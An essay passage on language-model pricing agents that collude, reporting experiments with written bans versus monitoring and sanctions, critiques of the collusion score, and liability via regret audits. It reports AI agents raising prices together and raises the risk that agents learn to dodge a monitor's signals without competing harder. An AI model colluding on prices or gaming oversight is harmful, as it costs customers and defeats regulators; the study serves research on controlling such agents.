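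Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, each firm's prompt included a written ban. In the third, a monitoring program checked public data for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. When it found them, a second program issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension. Firms could regain good standing by changing their behaviour. In every round, both firms saw notices explaining what was monitored and where they stood.

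The aim was to make collusion unprofitable, which requires the chance of detection times the penalty to be at least as large as the gain from colluding. In the two-seller market, each seller gains 2.8 a period by charging 5 instead of 3.33, so if the authority detects one case in four, the penalty must be at least 11.1.

Each condition had 90 runs, spread over three models and the three possible mixed pairs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how much the firms specialised and how concentrated each product's sales were.

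| Result | No rules | Written ban | Rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average score, GPT-5 Mini only | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |

Sanctions reduced the average score for all six combinations of models. The written ban had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini's score was higher under it. The programs sanctioned or warned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, so the existence of the rules alone does not explain the reduction under sanctions.

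But the score measures how firms divide the market, and they can divide it without harming customers. In the earlier experiment, a product's price was 100 minus half the total output, and the firms' costs per unit were 40 and 50. Competing firms would produce 46.7 and 26.7 units, giving a price of 63.3. The language models often settled on a split of about 80 and 5 units, which gives a price of 57.5. Customers would pay less than under competition, yet this split would count as severe collusion. The sanctions also targeted the signs that determined the score, so firms might have learned to avoid those signs without competing harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

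Garra measured prices directly. The damages he deducted from his agents' profits worked even though the agents did not know about them, and a search of the agents' notes found no clear sign that they suspected a regulator.

He also tried adding a third seller that picked random prices around the old competitive price of 1.47. This lowered the competitive price for the two language models to 1.38, but they charged even less, averaging 1.33 with the prompt that stressed profit and 1.29 with the other. He ran each prompt only seven times, and prices below the competitive level suggest the models were responding poorly to an erratic rival. In a real market, adding a seller would also require finding a firm willing to enter.

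### Who is responsible

Suppose two firms buy ordinary pricing software and tell it to maximise profit. The firms never think about collusion, but prices settle at 5. Neither firm intended this, and perhaps neither could have foreseen it.

The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Brave new world of robot cartels* (2017) questions whether a firm should be liable because its staff monitor the software's prices to maximise profit, if there is no evidence that people at the two firms communicated. This doubt is hard to dispute as long as the law requires an agreement.

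Regret offers a different ground for liability, because each seller's regret depends on its own prices. A firm can reply well to its rivals whatever they do, and Hartline and colleagues argue that it's fair to require this because suitable algorithms already exist. A firm that fails the audit would then be responsible for breaking a rule it could have followed. Foresight also becomes easier to prove, because a firm that has received an audit showing a regret of 3.1 can't claim afterwards that it didn't know.

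This ground is especially useful when no single firm makes a difference to the price. In the earlier four-seller example, removing one seller's threat left the price unchanged, so a court that asked whether each threat made a difference would have to excuse all four. But each seller could have earned much more for one period by undercutting the others, so all four would fail the audit.

The Kluwer post argues that punishing a supplier for designing the software would be like convicting a gun maker of a customer's murder. The comparison is reasonable for a supplier that sells a program once and never learns who uses it, but much weaker for one that runs the software for two competitors and can see both firms' prices, because that supplier can foresee a result that neither client can. Even a supplier that never sees its clients' prices has some warning, because of Douglas and colleagues' proof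 about competitors that buy the same deterministic program. According to Hartline and colleagues, competitors that coordinate through a third party on an algorithm known to produce high prices are already acting illegally.

Holding the pair responsible as a unit would achieve little, because two competing firms have no shared money to pay a fine. The court would have to fine each firm separately, and it would still need a reason to fine each one.

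Sometimes a firm that charges a high price has done nothing wrong. Seller A charges 0.5 only because that is the best reply to B's random prices, so fining A would punish it for B's conduct. If B didn't know that its pricing would keep A's price high, there may be no good reason to punish B either. An authority could still help another seller enter the market or order B to change its program, because preventing further harm doesn't require finding anyone to blame.
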